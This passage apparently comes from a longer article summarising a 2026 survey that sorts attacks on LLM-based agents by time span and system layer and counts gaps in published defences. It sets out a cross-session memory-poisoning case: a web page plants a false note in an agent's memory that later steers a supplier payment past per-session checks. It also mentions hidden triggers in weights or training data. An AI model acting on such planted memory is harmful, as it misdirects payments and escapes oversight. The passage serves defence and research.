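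None of these schemes includes time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they take effect within one run of the model, over a session or across several sessions. A fourth class covers hidden triggers in the weights or training data, as well as harm that builds up without any single malicious input. Chu combined these four classes with seven layers of an agent system, including its memory and tools, and placed 116 papers on the grid. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. One person did all the sorting, and companies may use defences they haven't published, so the count is approximate.

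An agent might read a web page in March that plants a false note in its long-term memory, then follow that note in April when paying a supplier. The check on the March session would find no harmful action, and the check on the April payment would find no suspicious text from outside. The agent in the first table therefore also needs a check on every memory write and a record of where each note came from. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so a developer who adds this protection has no standard way to measure how well it works.
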